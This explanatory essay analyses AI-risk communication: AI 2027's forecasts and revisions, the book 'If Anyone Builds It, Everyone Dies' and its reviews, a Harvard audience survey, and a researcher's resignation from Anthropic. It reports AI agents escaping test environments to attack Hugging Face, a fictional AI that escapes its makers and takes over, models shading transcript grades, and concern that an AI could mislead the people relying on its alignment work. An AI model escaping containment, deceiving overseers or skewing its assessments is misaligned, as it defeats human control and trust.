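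Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000 and that YouTube's records showed 46.4 million minutes. Those figures give about 155 minutes per dollar before any adjustment, nearly five times the estimate. Abramovitch had deliberately counted the value of Miles's time as well as his grants, so the true figure depends on what a year of Miles's work is worth. But the final score depends mostly on the audience rating of 12, and choosing 4 instead would cut the score by two thirds.

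Even so, the AI in Context video compares well with advertising on raw viewing time per dollar. By the end of 2025 people had watched it for 1.4 million hours. It cost about $160,000 including staff time, which works out to more than 500 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch calculated that a Super Bowl advertisement buys about 8. Mox, a San Francisco events space where Chen had considered running a programme for video makers, advertised a paid fellowship for them as "an opportunity for attention arbitrage".

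However, watch time doesn't measure persuasion, because it includes people who already agree and people who are watching to mock the presenter. The average viewer of the AI in Context video watched less than a third of it, and 80,000 Hours says it doesn't have good data on who watched or whether they did anything differently afterwards.

The video maker Michaël Trazzi argues in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* that viewer minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. His best example is a video by the channel Siliconversations, entirely about how quick it is to email a politician about AI. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. A more polished video from another channel promoted the same email tool and got 1.4 million views, but Trazzi understands that it produced many fewer emails. Trazzi was not a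 neutral critic, because he thought Abramovitch had underrated Trazzi's own channels, but this comparison doesn't involve them.

Emails are a better measure than minutes watched if the goal is political pressure. But they can't show that the video persuaded anyone, because the senders may already have been worried and only needed a link.

### The year in the title

AI 2027 uses that year because it was its authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely. They could still think the event would probably come later. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 45% to later or never. The modal year is 2027, but the chance of the event happening by the end of that year is only 30%. The median, the point at which the cumulative chance reaches 50%, falls in 2029.

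Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), published the same day as the story, explained that Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Other members of the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. But far more people see a title than read an explanation of the difference between a mode and a median. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the team added a note to the top of the website to prevent misunderstandings.

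By then they had moved to later dates. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his timeline, which was true, but people who thought he had promised 2027 could easily take it as an admission of failure. The next month, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the story with events. It estimated that progress on the things they could measure was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%. For example, they had expected AI to score 85% on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.

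Then their forecasts moved earlier again, first in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* and then sharply in November. The authors changed the event they were forecasting, so the estimates are easy to misread.

| Date of estimate | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI rapidly improving itself | Kokotajlo's median 2028, others later |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo's median 2029, Lifland's early 2030s |
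| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | All the authors say likely in 2027 |

### A flaw in the calculations

In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025), examined the calculations behind the forecast's date. They relied on METR's measure of an AI's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, judged by how long the same tasks take a skilled person. AI 2027 gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling of this horizon would take less time than the one before. *The practical value of flawed models* notes that much of titotal's critique is aimed at this accelerating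 curve.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take 39 months, twenty take 53, and no number of them takes more than 60 (6 ÷ 0.1). An AI whose time horizon is a thousand times shorter needs about ten more doublings to reach the same goal. At a steady six months each, those would add five years, but here going from ten doublings to twenty adds only 14 months. The forecast therefore hardly depends on how capable AI is today, even though that ought to be one of its most important inputs.

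Lifland checked titotal's critique for errors before it came out, accepted some of its points and revised the model, though titotal thought most of the objections still stood. Lifland mainly argued that the model was the "least bad" one available and that publishing it allowed others to find its faults. One argument for the curve itself is that somebody who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings may well be easier than early ones.

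That makes faster doublings plausible, but it doesn't tell us how much faster, and the forecast depends heavily on that number. AI 2027's forecasters later said something similar. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses", because people strongly disagree about the shape of the curve and nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation of coding. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. So titotal was largely right about the model. That doesn't show 2027 was the wrong year, since a bad model can still give a roughly correct date.

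### The update of November 2026

METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. The extra progress is 0.9 of the old rate, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

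Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model. They now think that at some point in 2027 a company will probably have AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, unless the industry deliberately slows down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Kokotajlo wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger.

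Much of this rests on one investigation of one company. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on assumptions about how hard the tests were. METR had evidence that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, but removed it from the public version, and it described the 80% as a guess. Lifland and colleagues checked their conclusion with several simpler methods, most of which pointed to the second half of 2027 and one to mid-2028. But these methods rely on some of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

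Others moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

Forecasters should change their estimates when the evidence changes, and these authors published their reasons each time. But people who saw only the headlines learned that the authors had predicted 2027, backed away from that date, and then returned to it, which can look like guesswork. The new evidence is about speed, and it makes the first half of the story, in which AI takes over AI research, more believable. METR's figures can't show whether such an AI would turn on the people who built it.

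## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: a warning stated without hedging

The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) is its thesis, and "it" is superintelligence. "We do not mean that as hyperbole," write Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. They were far less tentative than the *AI 2027* forecasters, who gave probabilities and kept revising them.

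The thesis is still narrower than it sounds. In *Book Review*, Zvi Mowshowitz states it as the claim that everyone dies if somebody builds superintelligence in circumstances and with methods similar to today's. Mowshowitz would add "probably". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't say when somebody will build it, and holds that people could still decide not to. MIRI thinks it would be tragic never to build smarter-than-human systems, but that humanity should wait until it knows how to do so safely.

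### The argument, the invented catastrophe and the treaty

The first part of the book argues that superintelligence would kill us. Developers train a modern AI system, rather than writing it line by line, by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what its goals are. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training makes an AI good at achieving goals without determining which goals it will have. They compare it to evolution, which favoured ancestors who had many children but produced people who use contraception. They argue that an AI with the wrong goals would want resources we need to live, and that it would beat us as a chess program does, though nobody can predict its moves.

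Many chapters open with a parable. In the first, gods compete to see whose species will dominate the Earth. The second part of the book is one long story about an AI called Sable, which escapes its makers' control and uses a virus to justify taking over. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explains that the story deliberately leaves out any sudden leap in ability. Sable gets stuck at about human level, partly to show that the danger doesn't depend on such a leap.

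In its third part, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI. Under the proposed treaty, governments would gather the chips used for AI in places they can monitor, and nobody else could own more than eight. Governments would also outlaw research that makes AI more capable and, as a last resort, destroy data centres that broke the rules. Narrow systems that don't threaten human survival, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, might be exempt.

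### Why MIRI speaks so bluntly

MIRI worked mainly on technical research until about 2022. In April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that its new strategy was "death with dignity", saying that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem. He posted this on April Fool's Day, but Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls it only "ostensibly" a joke. Two years later MIRI said it would try to persuade governments to shut down development of the most advanced AI. Its plans included a short book for general readers and an online reference for the complications the book would have to leave out.

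In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI gives three reasons for refusing to soften the message. First, many other organisations already take the diplomatic approach, and some of their staff agree with MIRI in private but say something weaker in public. Second, audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. Third, MIRI wants measures so drastic that it thinks only the full message could justify them. It accepts that some people may stop listening or stop inviting its staff to meetings.

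Soares develops the second reason in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, to say much more plainly that AI could cause extinction. The final bill more or less asked companies for annual safety reports. Soares thinks a politician will find that suspicious, because people who really expected everyone to die would ask for more than reports. He points out that prominent Republicans spoke of AI regulation as a gift to China or to big technology companies rather than a response to an extinction threat.

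One of the drafters drew the opposite lesson, that the bill might have become law if it had been slightly less controversial. Soares admits that the bill's failure fits both views. His critics often miss that he distinguishes courage, by which he means saying what you believe, from an arrogant tone, which he accepts can cause a backlash.

### Sales and endorsements

The book soon became a *New York Times* bestseller, and MIRI (2025) called the launch a success. But bestseller lists can't show how many buyers were new to the subject, and Soares had asked people already worried about AI to order early to help the book get onto the lists. According to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, MIRI's fundraiser that winter raised $3.4 million including matched donations, the most in the institute's history but only 56% of its target.

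The book drew surprising endorsements from Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser on national security. Soares says MIRI approached about seven national security professionals, and that five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement. He takes this as good evidence that people are ready to hear about the danger if someone speaks bluntly.

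It is weaker evidence than he suggests. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, although some of the officials praised the book privately. An endorsement also doesn't show that someone accepts the thesis. The security expert Bruce Schneier endorsed the book but is quite sceptical that AI will cause extinction, according to a commenter on *New Endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Still, the same names would have been less striking on a book with a bland title, according to another comment there.

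### What reviewers objected to

Newspaper and magazine writers disagreed sharply about the book. The *Guardian*'s reviewer found it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow", and the science editor of *The Times* thought its claims were credible and hoped they were wrong. Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic* that the authors were earnest but had no scientific case. Steven Levy of *Wired* found their scenarios too bizarre to believe but could not be sure they were wrong.

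Some critics rejected a particular step of the argument. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. When the review was reposted, its author added newer evidence against this complaint. Anthropic had asked AI models to grade transcripts. The models gave favourable grades about 74% of the time when a bad grade would get the transcript's author "punished", but only 3% of the time when a good grade would do so. The models seem to have acted on something like a preference, though not wanting to punish someone is very different from wanting power.

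The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected on statistical grounds that the AI in the story has to build biological weapons, blackmail people and escape detection, and a long chain of unlikely events is very unlikely. Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that the AI tries many plans and needs only one to work. If it had ten independent plans, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But real plans might not be independent, since a discovery that ruined one could alert people to the rest.

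People who also worry about AI catastrophe most often complain that the book's arguments show it to be possible or likely, but not nearly certain. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, calls the first two parts the best available explanation of the basic risk for general readers. He was still not persuaded of the thesis, and thought the last part, on what to do, was "pretty bad". He expects the world to change a lot before anyone builds superintelligence, in ways that might make it easier to align.

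Reviewers also disagreed about the style. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but was "a chore to read". The writer John Pressman objected to the parables because a real threat "does not begin with Once Upon a Time". Kelsey Piper thought the first half was weaker, while Timothy Lee, who rejects the central argument, liked the first few chapters best. None of these people is the intended reader. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book less coherent than the authors' earlier work. But she acknowledged that it was for people who haven't read millions of words on the subject, and that she couldn't guess whether it would convince them. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* is by someone closer to that audience, who mostly found in the book the simple, clear argument that had been missing elsewhere.

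Other reviewers criticized the authors and the people around them. The *New York Times* reviewer compared the book to a Scientology manual, and the *Washington Post* reviewer said it seemed to come from "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored". Such comparisons are easy to make because Yudkowsky is central to the rationalist community, but Piper writes in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that the only question that matters is whether the book is correct.

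### William MacAskill's criticism

The effective altruist philosopher William MacAskill was disappointed by the book. In a short review on Twitter, which got more than 100,000 views, he wrote that it skips the crucial period between today's AI and strong superintelligence, when people could use each generation of AI to help align the next. He also thought the proposed ban was extremely unlikely, might let slower companies catch up, and distracted from more achievable measures.

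Bensinger replied that gradual progress doesn't remove the danger. A ruler may feel safe from a coup because his general gets only one new soldier a day, but the general's good behaviour while his army is small doesn't show what he will do once it is big enough to seize power. Bensinger also doubts that AI can do the alignment work for us, because a system clever enough to solve the problem may be clever enough to mislead the people relying on it. He added that calling a policy such as the ban unlikely can make it less likely.

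The analogy is a good answer to anyone who thinks slow progress guarantees safety, but MacAskill doesn't think that. In his reply to Bensinger, he put the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, called the current situation crazy, and said the option of slowing down would be extremely valuable. He wants to try many measures at once, each of which would help a little. He couldn't find a reason in the book to be confident that all of them together would fail and that only a worldwide halt would make a difference.

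MacAskill also worried that readers might decide humanity is doomed because a ban will never happen. He described talking to someone who took the risk of AI takeover very seriously and was rich enough to double the money going to AI safety. The conversation failed because this person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* was a big part of the reason. Even so, he was undecided about whether the authors' message does more good than harm.

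### The survey at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares presented the book in a public talk at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how the audience responded. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for 35, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. One was that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

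About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Afterwards, 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

The paper reports that the median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change sound larger than it was. Participants chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

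The survey also asked whether respondents agreed with the one-sentence statement from 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Overall agreement had little room to rise and went from 93% to 96%, while strong agreement went from 73% to 85%. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed.

People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more:

| Heard or read about the risk before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
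|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row is based on two people who lowered their estimates, so it can't show that the talk made experts less worried. Only one participant had heard nothing about the subject, so the survey provides almost no evidence of how the book affects such people.

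The audience was unusual because people who attend an evening talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are already interested. Their average estimate before the talk was 50.5%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. The study had no comparison group, and some participants may have given a high number to be agreeable, although their answers were anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey. If they left because the talk hadn't impressed them, the results exaggerate its effect. Soares is one of the paper's two authors.

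The survey shows that people who choose to attend such a talk tend to leave somewhat more worried, at least for the moment, even after hearing counterarguments. The survey can't show whether the blunt message caused the increase, because nobody heard a milder one.

### Whether to say it with certainty

Soares and his critics are partly arguing about two different questions, whether people should say what they believe and whether the evidence justifies the belief. A researcher who expects disaster but tells a senator that AI "raises some concerns" misleads the senator. So does a researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 10% but says that everyone will die.

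There is some evidence that cautious language misleads. MacAskill's review called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important", and Bensinger thought this might be a polite way of describing a chance of one in 10,000. If a professional can misread a philosopher that badly, a busy politician might too. But Shlegeris understood the same review correctly, and Bensinger admitted that he had been overconfident in his reading. Soares also describes a dinner with an elected official at which other guests would go no further than suggesting that AI might help Iran obtain nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe us out, and that this could start within three years. The official didn't need a gentle introduction, though others might.

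The evidence that certainty reduces trust is about as thin. MacAskill's potential donor is one person, and MacAskill was guessing about the cause. In the Oxford dissertation's experiment, the frightening article raised concern the most even though readers found it less credible than the others. Several reviewers of the book reacted similarly. Marcus said it deserved "an immense amount of salt", yet agreed that nobody has solved the alignment problem and that governments should be more concerned. A better test would be to give people two versions of the same chapter, one saying that everyone will die and the other that everyone might, and later ask them what they believe and whom they trust.

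Olvera's more serious charge, based on many conversations, is that most people who sound certain of doom actually see a smaller but real chance of it and exaggerate to get others to act. If so, they are adjusting their message to suit the audience, which is what MIRI accuses everyone else of doing. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to be exaggerating, since he sounded just as certain when addressing fellow rationalists in 2022, when he had no book to promote.

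A sincere speaker can still give a false impression of what other experts think. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that most people in AI safety, including him, are uncertain and confused, and that MIRI offers "moral clarity" instead. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%. Soares advises telling dismissive listeners that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share the concern. That is a fair reply to someone who sees nothing to worry about, but few of those authorities think disaster is nearly certain. Speakers can avoid misleading listeners by stating their own view plainly and adding that most experts put the risk lower.

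Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason to insist on near-certainty, because it makes smaller measures look useless. Independent audits that would halve a 10% risk are well worth having, but they hardly matter if disaster is almost certain without a halt. The case for a halt doesn't need near-certainty, though. Bensinger points out that you would keep your family off a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

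## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Five days later the first post had 169 million views. People inside the industry had been giving similar warnings since 2023, but none had spread as widely.

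### What Coxon wrote and who agreed with him

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He warned that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. In his most quoted sentence, he wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He added that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private.

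He then explained why he thought they keep building it. He believed that many people at OpenAI have not really absorbed what is at stake, and that people at Anthropic have, but want to get there first because they expect everyone else to act irresponsibly. Coxon thought a private company should not be making that gamble. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down, but said that preventing a global race might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable. In the last post, he asked researchers at AI companies to "call for different conditions".

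Within a day, current Anthropic employees publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

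The technology blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Amodei had just published an essay on pacing AI development, which he said did not mean halting it. He shared Coxon's view of the danger but did not accept that it might require a ban.

Some news articles made these statements stronger, and one made Hubinger's estimate seem less pessimistic than it was. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened with three researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", although Hubinger's ten-year period runs to 2036. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quoted Hubinger correctly, then described Anthropic as "not on a path" to a solution, which is more definite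 than "not clearly on track". Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) called Hubinger's figure close to the 10% that AI researchers typically gave for a catastrophic loss of control in a 2022 survey. But the survey question set no deadline, while Hubinger's figure covers only ten years, so Hubinger is considerably more pessimistic than they were.

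### How far the posts spread

The first post had 86 million views by the next morning (Harding, *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*) and 150 million by the following afternoon. Later copies of the post embedded in Geudens (2026), *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*, and Osterhout (2026), *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, show 167 million and 169 million, so nearly nine tenths of those views came in the first two days.

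These figures are views, not people. X can count the same person more than once, and it also counts people who scroll past without reading. The view counts therefore don't establish the Associated Press's claim that the posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). The post received about one like for every 200 views. Still, the story reached people who seldom read about AI. The celebrity website TMZ covered Coxon's interview with Anderson Cooper in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

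Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the resignation with earlier warnings for *Fortune*:

| Warning | What it said | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, May 2023 | Human-level AI may be much closer than he had thought | An interview in the *New York Times*; no comparable count |
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million views |
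| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| AI company employees' letter, July 2026 | The US government should support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI | More than 1,100 signatures |
| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by 2030 | 169 million views in five days |

*Fortune*'s journalists used generative AI as a research tool for this article, so its figures need checking. The embedded copies of the posts confirm the scale of Coxon's audience. The figures for Leike and Sharma are less certain, because paddo gives nearly the same ones but cites the *Fortune* article, so it isn't independent confirmation. *Fortune* has also published two different counts of the July letter's signatories, one of which is Nolan's figure of more than 1,300. Still, only a huge error would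 undermine the comparison. Even if Leike's post had 20 million views, Coxon's would have had more than eight times as many.

Hinton's audience is harder to compare, because newspapers and broadcasters around the world reported his departure and nobody counted their combined audience. His warning may have reached a large share of the people who later saw Coxon's.

### What politicians did in the following days

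Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

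*‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, described the reaction as broader than the response to earlier warnings because it included politicians who rarely speak forcefully about AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" and said that he, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, were working on legislation.

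Much of this was already under way. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on that legislation for "quite a while", and Sanders was already drafting his bill. Representative Ted Lieu responded by promoting a bill he had already introduced, which would require developers to build an off switch into AI systems. The House had only four working days left before the November election, and its Republican leaders gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent. Coxon seems to have given politicians a reason to talk about plans they already had, which helps anyone who wants those plans to pass.

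The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Critics of MIRI's blunt style would expect this reaction, but the lawmaker still supported a select committee on AI.

### Why this warning spread and others did not

The July letter drew far less attention than Coxon's posts did two months later, although more than a thousand people signed it, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Comparing the two is a good way to test the proposed explanations, because anything equally true of the letter cannot fully explain why the posts drew so much more.

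Coxon told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left after four months. Anthropic employees receive shares only after six. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a reported valuation of up to $2 trillion, so he may have lost a lot of money. That possible loss makes his resignation a costly signal, an action that would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it, and makes it hard to argue that he was advertising for Anthropic. He kept his OpenAI shares, but a ban on more capable models would presumably make those worth less.

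Coxon's decision to give up shares is decent evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong. It also doesn't explain why the thread spread early on, because he didn't mention shares in it and his first post already had 115 million views when Axios reported what he had given up. The public hardly noticed when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, even though he was prepared to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth.

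paddo thinks the response from Coxon's colleagues set this resignation apart from earlier ones. The company had mostly stayed silent about those, but this time the person in charge of alignment agreed with Coxon and gave a number for the risk. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, also found the replies more shocking than the resignation. Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people who privately hold a view say so once they see others doing it. The organisers of the 2023 statement had hoped for something similar when they collected signatures.

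This explanation fits what seems to have surprised people. In an October 2025 YouGov survey, 53% of Americans already thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). But many didn't know that AI researchers thought so too. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described millions of people discovering that experts routinely discuss the odds, and Doyle (2026), in *Will AI kill us all?*, was surprised at how few had known.

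Far more insiders backed the July letter, so insider confirmation alone does not explain why the post spread. Hubinger's bluntness may have mattered more than his position, because "AI could kill all humans" is harder to ignore than "deliberately pacing" AI development. Colleagues may also have replied partly because the post was already spreading.

**AI agents that broke into real companies.** Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their models had escaped testing environments and entered real computer systems. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which Coxon called a "warning shot". *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that this gave the public a tangible example of AI going rogue. It also made Coxon easier to believe. But most participants in Engagious's tests that summer had not heard of the attack, and the July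 letter, like Coxon's resignation, came after it.

**Anger about data centres and jobs.** Lichtenberg argues that the public had become more receptive for other reasons. Polls found that most Americans turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% told Reuters/Ipsos that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. People also worried about losing work to AI.

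Someone who resents AI companies over an electricity bill may well enjoy sharing a post that says those companies are reckless. That could explain why Coxon got more attention than Leike, who resigned before data centres were a national issue, but not why he got more than the July letter. To test this explanation, researchers would need to know whether the people who shared the post were angry about data centres.

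Unlike the letter, Coxon's resignation was also a simple story about one young man quitting his job, and people tend to respond more to an individual than to a large group.

Luck probably played a large part in how widely Coxon's posts spread, because small early differences can decide what becomes popular. In a 2006 experiment, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts sent thousands of people to eight separate copies of a music website, where visitors could see how often others using the same copy had downloaded each song. One song ranked first out of 48 on one copy and 40th on another. Nobody can repeat September 2026 to test this for Coxon's posts, but they probably would not have spread widely every time.

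### Why popularity is not evidence

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for the process by which a belief becomes more convincing because people keep hearing it. We tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily it comes to mind. When people talk about a danger, it comes to mind more easily, so others take it more seriously and talk about it too. Some people who doubt it keep quiet because they don't want to seem foolish or uncaring, so there may appear to be much more agreement than there is.

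Even careful people can produce a cascade. Suppose a warning is equally likely to be right or wrong, and each person who hears it has a private hunch that is correct 70% of the time. They announce their verdicts one after another. If the first two people say the warning is right, a third person with the opposite hunch is outnumbered two to one and has good reason to agree with them. Because the third person would agree whatever their hunch, their verdict adds no information, and everyone after them has the same reason to agree. Even if a million people agree, the chance that they are correct is 0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%, the same as after the first two verdicts.

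The 169 million views are weaker evidence than that, because a view doesn't show what the viewer concluded. The warning's rapid spread doesn't show that it was a panic either, since, as Lichtenberg notes, a cascade can amplify a true claim as readily as a false one.

The knowledge of the people at the start of a cascade is more useful. Hubinger works on alignment at Anthropic, so he is a very good source for the claim that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence. His 10% estimate is a personal judgment about something that has never happened. He also used to work at MIRI, so he and the people who have long warned about AI did not reach their views independently.

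### What critics said was missing

Several journalists complained that Coxon had not revealed anything. Ian Krietzberg of *Puck* said Coxon had disclosed no private information about either company and no specific wrongdoing. Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted this would lead to terrible policy. Forlini wanted emails, screenshots or examples of executives ignoring warning signs.

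Coxon largely conceded the point about wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he worried about the future because people under pressure to race have to cut corners. His complaint is coherent, since someone can object to a race between companies without accusing any of them of misconduct, and evidence of misconduct wouldn't show whether superintelligence is dangerous. But the claim that "neither company is acting responsibly" then rests on his judgment, which readers cannot check.

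Coxon had also been at Anthropic only a short time. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that he could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon says he was there for four months, although paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would make it about two months at most. A reader of the first post could easily have assumed he had been there much longer. However, he had previously done the same kind of research at OpenAI, and Hubinger's agreement doesn't depend on how long Coxon had been at Anthropic.

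Coxon was too confident when he wrote that no other human activity was as dangerous as developing AI. He offered no comparison to support the claim, and Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* replied that a country with the world's largest nuclear arsenal was at war.

### Nothing for most readers to do

Forlini's better criticism is that Coxon's posts didn't tell readers what to do. When a friend who reports on the arts asked her about "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it", she could find no answer in the posts. She overstates the point when she writes that Coxon suggested no legislation, since he mentioned a temporary ban. But he didn't explain how the ban would work or ask the public to support it. His only direct request was to researchers at AI companies, who were a tiny fraction of his audience.

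Research on health warnings suggests this omission matters. In a 1965 experiment by Howard Leventhal and colleagues, about 3% of students who read only a booklet about the dangers of tetanus later got an injection, compared with about 28% of those who also received a map to the clinic and help planning when to go. A more frightening booklet made students more likely to say they wanted the injection, but it didn't make them more likely to get one.

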